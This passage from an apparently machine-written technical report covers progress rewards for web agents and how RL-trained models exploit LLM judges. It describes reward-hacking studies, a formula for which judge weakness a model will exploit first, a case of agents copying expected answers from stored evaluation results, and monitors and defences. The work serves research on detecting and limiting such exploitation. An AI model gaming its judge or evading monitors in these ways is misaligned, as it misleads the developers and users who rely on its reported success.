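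MiRA's experiment trained the agent on demonstrations first, which avoided a severe cold start. When reinforcement learning began, the agent typically completed one or two subgoals and then stalled. Partial credit should be most useful in that situation, so the result is little evidence of whether the added reward would help agents that cannot begin a task.

BEACON's results suggest that subgoals can help a weak agent if it sometimes reaches them. The smaller Qwen model solved 0.7% of ScienceWorld tasks before training and 45.3% afterwards. At the start of training on ALFWorld, almost all samples had an advantage near zero with GRPO, compared with 45% of samples with BEACON.

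In experiments by Mohajer Hamidi and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B solved 0.3% of WebShop tasks before training and none after training with GRPO, GiGPO or HiPER. At a 0.3% success rate, the 128 attempts in one update would include a success only about a third of the time. A low starting rate does not always prevent learning, however. STAC raised the same model to 15.3%, and GRPO raised Qwen3-0.6B from 0.3% to 35.9% on ALFWorld.

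When an agent cannot reach the first subgoal, a developer can add demonstrations, train on easier tasks first, or start some attempts from a later point in the task. Splitting the first subgoal into smaller ones helps only if the agent can reach one of them.

### Where current agents stand

MiRA's 43.0% is higher than the scores in the same table for GPT-4-Turbo (17.6%), GPT-4o (13.9%) and Gemini-2.5-Pro (23.0%). Those models are old by late-2026 standards and were not trained on the benchmark's websites. Newer Gemini and OpenAI models came out during the study, but Wang and colleagues did not rerun their experiments with them. The comparison therefore does not show that a small trained agent beats current general-purpose models.

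Subgoals also helped Gemini-2.5-Pro without training. In March, Wang and colleagues had it check at each step which subgoals it had completed and which came next. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%. The largest gain was on GitLab, from 30% to 50%. The checking also made it reason more, which may explain part of the improvement.

Progress reward may add less to agents that already succeed often. BEACON's advantage over GRPO was smaller with the larger Qwen model on all three benchmarks, falling from 24.2 to 15.2 points on ScienceWorld and from 18.8 to 13.6 on WebShop. ALFWorld leaves little room for improvement, since HiPER's 7-billion-parameter agent solved 97.4% of the tasks. Testing whether progress reward helps a current model would require longer tasks that the model starts well but seldom finishes.

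## Detecting and limiting exploitation of the judge

An agent exploits the judge when it gets approval without doing what the judge is supposed to check. Researchers usually call this reward hacking. The agent doesn't have to intend to deceive, because training makes rewarded behaviour more likely and a mistaken "yes" gives the same reward as a correct one.

Suppose the judge always passes a certain kind of unfinished attempt, which makes up 2% of an agent's attempts. If each of six training phases doubles the odds of this kind of attempt, it makes up 57% of attempts by the end. The judge is then wrong about more than half of the attempts, even though it has not changed. Testing the judge before training cannot rule this out, because the test covers only attempts by the untrained agent.

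Zhao, Liu and colleagues (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) came across the problem when one of their training runs collapsed. The model in training ended up writing only short opening phrases, without any reasoning, and the judge kept rewarding them. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a much larger model than most judges in the experiments below.

### Extra openings in a subgoal method

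A judge that marks four subgoals at each of 11 steps gives 44 answers per attempt, while an outcome judge gives one. Each answer could mistakenly give the agent credit. If marks are permanent, the agent keeps the credit from a single mistaken "yes".

The agent also writes part of the evidence it is judged on. In MiRA, it adds a comment to each action saying which element it is using, and it can note what it found on the page. If the outcome judge sees these comments in the action history, training can reward the agent for writing convincing ones. Text that the agent types into a page creates a similar problem, since a judge may later mistake it for evidence from the website.

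MiRA has another weak point because its progress reward comes from the predictor rather than the subgoal judge. An agent could learn to reach pages that resemble the end of a successful attempt, and the predictor might give it credit even if the subgoal judge would correctly find no subgoal complete. With a shaping weight of 0.3, a first action that raised predicted progress from 0 to 1 would earn 0.3. That is nearly as much as real success on the eleventh action, which is worth 0.35 at the start after discounting.

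Wang and colleagues compute progress scores only for attempts that the outcome judge passed. If the judge passes an attempt with a wrong answer, that attempt earns the full reward for success and also enters the predictor's training data as an example of a finished task. But the filter also offers some protection, because a false subgoal mark can affect training only if the outcome judge passes the whole attempt.

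### Does a stronger judge help?

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers and stayed fixed. The judge's approval kept rising, while the share of correct answers peaked at 72.6% and then fell. Kenton and colleagues argue that exploitation is worst when the judge is weaker than the model it judges.

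In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Haosen Wang tested whether this gap in ability matters or only the quality of the judge. Wang paired two models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, with several judges and trained the models on grade-school mathematics. Each judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's score threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions.

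The table shows the results for the smaller model, with each judge's AUROC before training. The last column gives accuracy on 200 problems outside the training set.

| Judge | AUROC | Wrong solutions accepted, before → steps 101–150 | Accuracy, before → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.89 | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.84 | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 28% → 76% | 33% → 30% |
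| OLMo-2-7B | 0.83 | 27% → 89% | 33% → 21% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.76 | 45% → 91% | 33% → 11% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 0.76 | 43% → 99% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.74 | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |

Even the best judge accepted about three times as many wrong solutions after training as before. Many of these were fluent but contained an ordinary mistake. In one, every step was right except the last sum, which came to 31 instead of 41.

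To compare judges with different starting points, the study uses the *fooled fraction*,

$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0},$$

where FPR is the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepts and FPR₀ is that share before training. It is 0 at the start and reaches 1 if the judge accepts every wrong solution. For the Qwen2.5-3B judge in the table, it is (0.86 − 0.265)/(1 − 0.265), or 0.81.

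Across all 12 pairings of judge and trained model, judges with a higher AUROC ended up less fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% range −0.94 to −0.14). Being fooled correlated more weakly with the judge's lead in ability over the trained model (−0.30, with a range that includes zero). For example, the 3B judge paired with the 0.5B model had a larger lead than the 7B judge paired with the 1.5B model, but its fooled fraction reached 0.3 in about 17 training steps, compared with 45 for the 7B judge.

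These results favour choosing a better judge, but they do not show that the gap is irrelevant. Twelve pairings are too few to distinguish the two explanations statistically. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, so the experiment barely tests the case that worries Kenton and colleagues.

Haosen Wang also trained both models with the correct answers as reward. The larger one improved by 5.4 points, more than under any judge. The smaller one showed no clear improvement, so the judges don't explain its failure to learn. They probably caused its decline to 2% or 9%, however, since it stayed at 32% when the reward came from correct answers.

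Before any training, Gemma solves fewer WebArena-Lite tasks than Gemini-2.5-Pro, MiRA's subgoal judge, but it overtakes Gemini after training on the demonstrations. Judging a task is usually easier than doing it, but a judge that is initially more capable than the agent may not remain so throughout training.

### An experiment with yes/no checklists

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and scientific questions, using a reward that closely resembles subgoal marks. Each question came with a list of criteria. A judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met.

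Every 25 training iterations, a panel of three stronger models from different companies, none of which supplied reward, checked the same answers. Among the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to mark as met, the researchers calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. Focusing on what the model has just learned prevents credit it earned before training from hiding exploitation of the judge.

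| Subject | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
| Science | Rose from 63% to 75% | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two thirds of the newly awarded credit was undeserved. The model's score on HealthBench, an external medical test, peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the score was still improving at the last check.

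The judge wrongly credited criteria through three kinds of mistake, which were about equally common. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left it out. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a related point in place of the one required. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in almost the same proportions.

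MiRA's compound subgoals, such as adding three users to a project, make the first kind of mistake more likely. A judge that doesn't check for all three users may give full credit to an agent that adds only two.

A strong judge does not help if the list of criteria leaves out something important. In the same study, judges given the criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without them preferred the untrained model's. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed criteria but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. A web agent could likewise complete every subgoal and still give the user the wrong answer.

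### Predicting which weakness the model will find

A judge may have dozens of weaknesses, and a developer needs to know which ones matter. In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a simple measure. A weakness can shape behaviour only if the model produces the relevant kind of answer and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates by the number N of answers in each training step:

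$$\text{exposure}=N\times P(\text{model produces it})\times P(\text{judge accepts it}).$$

Suppose each training step has 256 answers. If 2% of them are one kind of bad answer and the judge accepts 60% of those, that kind is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. If another kind makes up only 0.5% of the answers but the judge accepts 90% of those, it is rewarded about 1.2 times per step. The formula predicts that the model will exploit the first kind sooner, even though the judge is more likely to accept an answer of the second kind.

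Lyu and colleagues tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, seven judges and 14 kinds of empty or manipulative answers to math problems. Exploitation occurred in 12 of their 36 main runs. In all 12, the kind of answer with the highest exposure came first. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted which kind would come first in six runs, and the model's own rate did so in two.

The model produced these answers on its own in only 19 of 174,760 sampled responses, so the researchers planted them in the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began. Control runs without planted answers showed no exploitation within 300 steps. The study therefore provides good evidence about which available weakness a model exploits first, but little evidence about how often models discover weaknesses unaided.

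Exploitation also appeared only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward may be the only reward in the group of answers that GRPO compares. Such a reward changed the model about 2.6 times as strongly as one on an easy problem. MiRA selects new tasks similar to those its agent has just failed, so exploitation could appear there too, although MiRA does not compare attempts in groups.

Blocking a weakness did not always stop the exploitation. When the researchers added a rule rejecting the kind of answer that had won an earlier run, the model began exploiting a different kind only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

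Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted weaknesses in the judge instead of the model. Their judge, Qwen3.5-27B, scored answers to health questions and instruction-following tasks. They added a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a chosen irrelevant feature, such as certain words, a particular layout or self-praise. They recorded the scores with and without the bonus, so they could see when the two diverged.

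Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It learned to exploit a feature sooner if good answers already tended to contain it, because training on good answers also reinforces whatever usually comes with them. On health questions, it took 68 steps to start exploiting a feature that was about equally common in good and bad answers, and 460 steps to start exploiting self-praise, which was more common in bad answers.

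The damage was sometimes large. Training with a bonus for self-praise lowered the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while training without the bonus raised it to 47.4.

A web agent is therefore most likely to exploit the judge through near misses that occur in ordinary work, such as filling in a form without submitting it. Agents do this often, every successful submission includes filling in the form, and a judge can easily mistake a filled-in form for a completed subgoal.

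### How far these results carry over to web agents

All the experiments above trained models to write single answers. Exploiting the judge could be harder for a web agent because the website produces much of the evidence, and an agent cannot make GitLab list a new member just by claiming to have added one. But it could also be easier, because agents often leave tasks half finished and so may need no planted examples to find a judge's weaknesses.

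The amount of training differs too. Each run by Lyu and colleagues produced 76,800 answers, and a weakness earned between 234 and 804 rewards before exploitation became visible. MiRA makes at most 2,400 attempts, by the earlier estimate. If the agent left a form unsubmitted in 5% of those attempts and the judge passed 30% of these failures, the mistake would earn only 36 rewards over the whole of training. The comparison is rough because MiRA uses a different algorithm and reuses old successes. Still, a judge that the agent did not exploit in MiRA's short training might be exploited in a run 30 times as long.

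*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) provides some evidence from agents that use tools over many steps. In one set of tests, the agents had access to stored results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers from them. These runs scored 100% on all six sets of tasks, while honest runs scored between 35% and 89%. The cause was poor isolation of the test environment, which even a perfect judge would not have fixed. In another case, an agent's wording moved closer to what the judge looked for and its score rose, but its precision at finding defects did not change.

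### MiRA's shift from stuck runs to wrong endings

MiRA's results contain a possible sign of exploitation. After Gemma was trained on demonstrations, about 33% of its runs got stuck midway. MiRA reduced this to about 21%, but the share of runs that ended with a wrong answer rose to about 31%.

Wang and colleagues interpret the change as progress because the agent now reaches an end state on the website, where the limits of its reasoning become visible, instead of stalling. They give two reasons for the wrong endings. Successful endings earn a large reward, so trained agents learn to finish even when they are unsure, and the outcome judge tends to overlook a wrong answer on the right page.

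The percentages, like the paper's other failure rates, may be shares of all runs or only of failed ones. The table treats them as shares of all runs on the 165 tasks, but the main comparison hardly depends on this choice.

| | After demonstrations | After MiRA |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 31% | 43% |
| Stuck midway | 33% | 21% |
| All other failures | 36% | 36% |

Stuck runs fell by about as much as successes rose. Even if the percentages refer only to failed runs, or to the full set of 812 tasks, stuck runs fell by 11 to 12 points and successes rose by about 12. Failures other than stuck runs stayed almost constant as a group, so the extra wrong endings mostly replaced failures such as giving up early. This supports the view that MiRA made the agent more capable overall.

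The table cannot show which runs moved from one group to another. Some agents may have learned to leave a loop by giving an answer, which changes the label from "stuck" to "wrong ending" without helping the user. The success rates also seem to depend partly on the outcome judge, so runs that it wrongly passed could account for some of the 12 points.

Whether the change is an improvement also depends on the task. A user can see that an agent is stuck and take over, but a wrong invoice total looks just like a right one, so the user may act on it.

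Wang and colleagues report a rise in wrong endings for all the trained agents, including ones that received no progress reward, so the rise is not good evidence against subgoal rewards in particular. The outcome judge is the more likely cause, though MiRA may add to the problem by training its predictor to output progress values that keep rising until the agent exits.

A developer could help settle the question by measuring how often the outcome judge passes runs that the benchmark's rules reject, both before and after training. If the judge passed 20% of these runs at first and 50% later, the agent would have learned to produce mistakes that the judge overlooks. A constant rate would fit the more favourable reading. The paper does not report these figures.

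### Signs to watch during training

The clearest sign of exploitation is that judged progress keeps rising while independently checked success does not. MiRA has several judges and models that can fail separately, so comparing them can also help locate the problem. After each phase, the developer should measure the following on a fixed set of tasks that the agent never trains on.

| What rises | What does not rise with it | Likely problem |
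|---|---|---|
| Predicted progress | The subgoal judge's marks | The agent exploits the predictor |
| The subgoal judge's marks | Marks from a separate judge | The agent exploits the subgoal judge |
| Marks from both judges | Checked success | The list omits part of the task, or both judges share a weakness |
| The outcome judge's pass rate | Checked success | The agent exploits the outcome judge |

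The success rate during training is a less reliable measure of improvement than the success rate on this fixed set. Models in training usually choose their outputs partly at random, and training can make them choose their most probable output more often without making that output any better. In one pairing that Haosen Wang examined, accuracy rose by 23 points with random sampling, but by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error, when the model always gave its most probable answer.

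An automated agent can also search training records for exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues built one that compares early and late answers, forms a hypothesis about what changed, and looks for the step at which the change began. It could see the scores but not which part came from the planted bonus. It found the starting point to within 16 steps in five of six runs and was 82 steps late in the other. Simpler monitors that looked at each step in isolation missed three of the six. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test did not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

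Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign of exploitation that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the criteria in view, then measured the probability it assigned to those same answers without the criteria. This probability should rise as the model learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. With the weak judge, it stopped rising midway through training, within 100 steps of when the outside panel's scores peaked, while the weak judge's own scores kept rising almost to the end. Developers could try the same measurement with subgoal lists, but none of these studies tested it on agents.

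### Defences

A second judge should come from a different model family and should never supply reward, because an agent rewarded by it would start to learn its weaknesses too. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) run such a judge every 20 training steps and track the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the second judge rejects. Checking 165 attempts after each of MiRA's six phases would cost about $50 with GPT-5.6-Luna or $810 with GPT-5.6-Sol, based on the per-attempt prices in *OSWorld-Pro*, which were for longer runs.

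Separate judges can work very well on clear cases. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of programming problems, GPT-5 detected every known case of reward hacking on unambiguous problems and raised one false alarm. *EvilGenie* also cautions that others have had less success on larger programs. Judges also share some weaknesses. Haosen Wang found that wrong solutions which had fooled the larger Qwen judges also partly fooled a Llama judge, so agreement between two judges is weaker evidence than it looks.

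Checks on the state of the environment avoid this problem. For example, a program can read the project's member list from the server and ignore everything the agent wrote. Hu and colleagues list web addresses, changes to the page and confirmed database transactions as useful evidence, but warn that such rewards can still be incomplete or open to gaming. Replacing the judge would mean writing a check for each of MiRA's machine-written training tasks, which would take a lot of work. Monitoring the judge is much easier because the benchmark already has rules for its own tasks.

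Impossible tasks are another easy way to check the judge. The copying in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* was discovered because the agents passed a test case that no agent could pass without cheating. A developer could add a few subgoals that cannot be completed, such as opening a menu option that does not exist, and count how often the judge marks them as done. The judge's verdicts on these subgoals should not count toward the reward.

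Fresh labels on the current agent's attempts can correct the predictor when the agent starts to behave in new ways. But MiRA's updates leave out failed attempts, so nothing corrects the predictor when it predicts high progress for an attempt that then fails. Fresh labels also cannot fix weaknesses in the subgoal judge, Gemini, because it would make the same errors on the new attempts. None of these studies measured how much fresh labels alone reduce exploitation.

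A small shaping weight limits how much the agent can gain from false progress, and MiRA's success rate fell at weights of 0.5 and 0.8. Wang, Hao and colleagues varied their planted bonus between 0.3 and 1.0 and found less benefit from keeping it small. A smaller bonus delayed exploitation, but exploitation then spread at nearly the same speed.

GRPO may explain this result. It divides rewards by their standard deviation within each group, so if one of eight failed attempts gets a bonus, its advantage is about 2.5 whether the bonus is 0.3 or 1.0. MiRA does not rescale rewards like this, so a small weight should protect it better. However, the weight does not affect the reward for final success, so it does not directly protect against exploitation of the outcome judge.

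Kenton and colleagues tested a defence in which a second copy of the model criticises each answer before the judge decides, and earns reward when the judge rejects the answer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% and no longer fell as training continued. The peak was 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% when the reward came from the correct answers. But the critic could exploit the judge too. In early experiments it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until the researchers limited each criticism to 150 words. For a web agent, a critic could point out that a user is missing from the member list, but this remains untested.

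Hand audits are slower but can reveal mistakes that every model makes. They are most useful on marks that the judge has recently begun to give, since new exploitation will show up there first. Detecting a rise in false marks from 20% to 40% with 80% reliability takes about 80 marks from the start of training and 80 from a later phase. The reviewer should record the kind of mistake behind each false mark. The developer can then decide which weakness to fix first by multiplying how often the agent makes each kind of mistake by how often the judge accepts it. The developer should repeat the audit after the fix in case the agent has started exploiting another weakness.

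## Keeping scores comparable across tasks

The same progress score can mean very different amounts of remaining work on different tasks. When MiRA's agent is asking a forum about running shoes, a score of 0.75 means it has written the post and only has to submit it. When it is liking all of a user's posts, 0.75 means it has liked one post, and dozens may remain.

Wang and colleagues train one progress predictor on all tasks. The instruction is part of its input, so with enough examples it could learn a separate scale for each kind of task. This is harder when tasks look alike but have different scales. Suppose one user has three posts in the forum and another has 31. After the second like, MiRA's formula gives a score of 0.875 on the short task and 0.758 on the long one. If the page doesn't show how many posts there are, and both tasks are equally common, the predictor learns the average,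 about 0.82, which is wrong for both.

The scale also determines how much the agent learns from each step, because MiRA applies the same shaping weight to every task.

### Equal credit for one click and for thirty

Suppose the longer task takes 34 steps: one to open the forum, two to find the user's posts, one to like the first post and thirty to like the others. Each of the four subgoals is worth 0.25. With a shaping weight of 0.3 and a predictor that reproduces the scores exactly, opening the forum earns 0.075, thirty times the 0.0025 earned by each of the last thirty likes.

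The gap is smaller in the actor target, which also counts some of the later progress. With λ = 0.5 and a discount of 0.9, the progress part of the target is 0.142 for opening the forum and 0.011 for a like halfway through the last subgoal, so the first is still more than twelve times the second.

This also gives the agent little reason to finish. With rewards discounted to the first step, the first four steps earn 0.19 in progress reward, and the other thirty earn 0.016, plus 0.031 for success. An agent that stops after liking one post therefore collects about 80% of the reward for the whole task.

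A fixed number of subgoals gives each subgoal the same value, but it does not ensure "consistent temporal granularity", as Wang and colleagues claim it does. Their filter may make the problem worse. It removes attempts of 15 steps or more from the predictor's initial data, so the predictor learns this kind of task from users with few posts. It may then predict a score near 1 after a few likes, leaving almost no reward for the rest.

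A developer could weight subgoals by their typical length or difficulty. The table compares these options using invented completion rates.

| Subgoal | Steps | Chance of completing it once reached | Equal weight | Weight by length | Weight by difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the forum | 1 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Find the user's posts | 2 | 60% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Like the first post | 1 | 90% | 0.25 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
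| Like the others | 30 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.49 |

Weighting subgoals by length gives every step the same credit. But for an attempt of typical length, the score is then the number of elapsed steps divided by the total, which a developer can calculate without a judge.

The difficulty weights use the chance p_k that an agent completes subgoal k once it has completed the earlier ones:

$$w_k=\frac{\ln p_k}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\ln p_j}.$$

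Finding the posts now counts for more than opening the forum because agents fail at it more often. The same score still corresponds to different chances of success on different tasks. With these weights, an agent with a score of 0.5 has a chance of success equal to the square root of its chance at the start, which is 49% on this task, where it starts at 24%, and 10% on a task where it starts at 1%.

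Difficulty weights also take many runs to estimate. If six of ten attempts complete a subgoal, the 95% confidence interval for its completion rate is roughly 26% to 88%. MiRA draws up to 400 new instructions per phase, so ten attempts at each would take up to 4,000 runs per phase, and the estimates would still be rough. The rates also change as the agent improves, so fixed weights would describe an earlier agent, but updating them would change the scale during training. Pooling similar subgoals from many tasks, such as "submit the form", would require fewer runs but hide differences between websites.

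### A judge can be strict on one website and lenient on another

Even with well-chosen weights, scores are not comparable if the judge applies different standards to different tasks. Lù and colleagues compared a GPT-4o judge with human experts on several benchmarks. For each benchmark, the table shows the agents' average success rate according to the judge and according to the experts.

| Benchmark | Success rate according to experts | According to the judge | Difference |
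|---|---|---|---|
| VisualWebArena, web tasks that involve images | 28.6% | 39.1% | +10.5 points |
| WebArena | 38.3% | 48.6% | +10.3 points |
| WorkArena++, multi-step office tasks | 15.0% | 13.2% | −1.7 points |

On WorkArena++, 37% of the attempts the judge passed had failed. The judge also rejected enough successful attempts to offset these errors in the average, so the average can be accurate even when many rewards are wrong.

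Uneven strictness can also affect which tasks the agent practises. MiRA chooses new tasks that resemble recent failures. Suppose the agent fails 60% of its attempts on each of two websites, and the outcome judge wrongly passes 10% of the failures on one and 40% on the other. The recorded failure rates are then 54% and 36%, so the second website supplies only 40% of the failures used to choose new tasks.

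A subgoal judge can distort the scale in a similar way. If it regularly misses one of four subgoals on the map site, and the developer leaves the final score at 0.75, a finished map task gets the same score as an unsubmitted forum post.

If a judge gives graded scores, a developer can set a different threshold for each domain. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, did this for judges that rated how strongly an answer showed reward hacking, aiming to flag at most 5% of honest answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the same Qwen3 model needed a threshold of 0.30 for programming and 0.70 for medical chat. For biographies, even the maximum threshold of 1.00 flagged 25% of honest answers, though that test had only 93 examples.

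Even with a separate threshold for each task, the judge caught 67% of the reward hacking in programming but only 14% in medical chat, while flagging about 3% of honest answers in both. This happened because its scores separated honest answers from reward hacking better in programming (AUROC 0.82) than in medical chat (0.69).

A judge that agrees with human reviewers on one set of tasks may agree less on another. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, a judge rated code quality from 1 to 5. After tuning on 15 directories, it gave exactly the same rating as the human reviewers on 80% of them. On the full set of 54 repositories, agreement fell to 51.9%. If the judge still matched 12 of the original 15 ratings, it matched only 16 of the other 39, or 41%. However, those 39 ratings came from a model calibrated on the human ratings, so some of the drop could reflect that model's errors.

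Four rounds of rewriting the judge's criteria did not improve agreement. Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before scoring raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five repositories.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) found that the ranking of judges also depends on the test. Among 21 judges, Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on a benchmark of human preferences between chat answers and twentieth on one that tests objective correctness. Results can carry over better between similar tasks. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared 30 combinations of language model and judging method on human-labelled attempts by agents that operate phones. The researchers chose the best combination on five benchmarks and tested it on a sixth, repeating this until each benchmark had been the test. On average, the chosen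 combination was only 2.2 percentage points less accurate than the best one for the test benchmark.

The most direct remedy is to have people label a sample of subgoals from every website. Reliably detecting that a judge wrongly marks 10% of unfinished subgoals as complete on one site and 30% on another takes about 62 unfinished subgoals from each site, or 310 across WebArena-Lite's five sites. At the average pace of the *OSWorld-Pro* annotators, about 13 labels an hour, labeling them would take at least 23 hours. It would probably take longer, because those annotators could label many steps of an attempt once they understood it.

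Comparing raw agreement between sites can be misleading. A judge might agree with people on 90% of marks on each of two sites. If the judge and the people each answer "yes" half the time on the first site, Cohen's kappa is 0.80. If they each answer "yes" only 10% of the time on the second, kappa is 0.44, because raters who mostly answer "no" often agree by chance. Reporting false "yes" and false "no" answers separately avoids this problem.

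### Second readings and new versions

A judge may also give a different verdict when it rereads the same attempt. When Wang and colleagues re-evaluated the released WebRL agent, rerunning the outcome judge changed the agent's success rate by 1 to 2 points, or two or three of the 165 tasks. More individual verdicts probably changed, since changes in opposite directions cancel out. Four to nine random flips would typically produce a net change of two or three.

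*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for language models in the German public sector, had a judge score 200 answers per task ten times. The 95% ranges for the average scores were only 0.009 to 0.021 wide, but neighbouring models in the ranking often differed by no more than that.

Individual judgments can be much less stable than averages. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 was the most consistent judge on a benchmark of chat answers, yet it gave the same judgment in all three readings for only 61.3% of cases. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), Yagubyan had two small OpenAI models choose between the same two answers 50 times for each of 29 questions. On average, 13.6% of the choices differed from the majority for that question. About a third of the questions had no differing choices, while 28% had them more than a fifth of the time. Yagubyan chose pairs of answers that were similar in quality, so a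 judge checking whether a forum post exists should be more consistent.

Repeated votes reduce this randomness but require more calls to the judge. In Yagubyan's data, it took a majority of 11 votes to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time. A developer could save money by asking twice and adding nine more votes only when the first two disagree. If 5% of answers differ from the majority, this takes an average of 2.9 calls instead of 11.

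MiRA's predictor already averages out much of this randomness, but neither averaging nor extra votes can correct a judge that is consistently wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports that LLaMA-3-8B gave exactly the same score again 97.3% of the time. Its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.59 on factual questions, but at only 0.03 on mathematics.

Replacing the model behind the judge can change its standards on every task at once. Wang, Gu and colleagues used the same prompt with several models to judge 205 attempts on AndroidWorld, a phone benchmark. The counts below match the percentages they reported. People judged 78 of the attempts (38%) successful.

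| Judge | Attempts passed | Successful ones among them | Apparent success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 84 | 73 | 41% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63 | 59 | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 91 | 73 | 44% |

A developer who switched from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 during training would see the success rate fall by 10 points even if the agent had not changed. With human labels, the developer can correct the average. If o is the share of attempts the judge passes, r its recall and f the share of failed attempts it passes, the estimated true success rate is

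$$\hat t=\frac{o-f}{r-f}.$$

For GPT-5-mini, this gives (0.410 − 0.087)/(0.936 − 0.087), or 38%. GPT-5.2's figures give the same result. The match is exact because the error rates come from the same 205 attempts, and estimates for new attempts would be less accurate. The formula also cannot identify which verdicts are wrong, so it helps with monitoring but does not correct the agent's rewards.

The choice of judge may affect the trained agent as well. Wang, Gu and colleagues trained agents with each of these judges and tested them with the benchmark's own rules. The best success rates on the easier tasks were 45.4% with GPT-5-mini, 42.6% with GPT-5.2 and 39.9% with Qwen. An agent trained with the benchmark's rules reached 54.6%. The gaps between the judges are small, and the final versions of the agents trained with GPT-5.2 and Qwen, as opposed to the best versions, tied on the full set of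 tasks.

Newer judges can make the opposite error from older ones. The GPT-4o judge that Lù and colleagues tested accepted many failed attempts. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), prompted language models judged attempts from the same benchmark with a precision of 77–89% but a recall of only 35–65%. They accepted fewer failed attempts but rejected many successful ones. The prompts also differed, so the newer models may not be the only cause.

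The simplest precaution is to keep the judge's exact version and prompt the same throughout training. Even rewording the prompt without changing its meaning altered the majority choice in 25% of Yagubyan's tests. Keeping one version means giving up improvements to the judge, and a company may withdraw a proprietary model before training ends. If a change is unavoidable, the developer should have the new judge relabel the stored attempts, so that the predictor does not learn from a mixture of two standards. Relabeling would cost about $120 with GPT-5.6-Luna, by the earlier estimate.

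A developer can also adjust a judge's strictness by changing the number of votes needed to pass an attempt. Wang, Gu and colleagues combined six judging methods that all used GPT-5-mini. Requiring three votes gave 90.0% precision and 93.3% recall, while requiring five gave 95.1% and 67.4%. On their 931 attempts, the stricter rule reduced false passes from about 51 to 17 but raised rejected successes from 33 to 160. The three-vote rule was about 91% accurate, almost the same as their best single method with GPT-5-mini. Voting was therefore more useful for setting strictness than for improving accuracy, and a developer could choose a different rule for each website.

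### Comparing attempts at the same task

A developer can remove some differences between tasks by comparing attempts only with others at the same task. Mohammadi (2026) used a similar comparison in *trajectory-judge* to test a judge of customer-support agents. He inserted a single fault into correct runs, then subtracted the share of original runs the judge flagged from the share of faulty runs it flagged.

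The judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that did not affect the reply, it flagged 34–76% of the faulty runs and exactly the same share of the original runs, because it saw identical text in both. Those flags were therefore not evidence that it had detected the faults. It flagged 84% of the runs with faults that broke the final outcome, but also about 45% of the originals, so only the 39-point difference reflected an ability to detect the faults.

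MiRA's reward uses changes in predicted progress, so an error that stays constant throughout an attempt cancels out. For example, if the predictor is 0.20 too high at every step, the change from one step to the next is unaffected. Methods that compare the scores of whole attempts can instead subtract the average score for the task.

The next table shows which judge errors this subtraction can and cannot correct. In four attempts, an agent tries to like all of a user's posts. Two attempts go through the forum, which is the route in MiRA's subgoal list, and two go through the user's profile. The score is the share of subgoals completed. One judge scores every attempt 0.20 too low. The other does not count the profile route as completing the first two subgoals, so it scores those attempts 0.50 too low.

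| Attempt | True progress | True progress minus average | Constant error: score | Score minus average | Route error: score | Score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum, first attempt | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.30 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Forum, second attempt | 0.75 | 0 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.75 | +0.25 |
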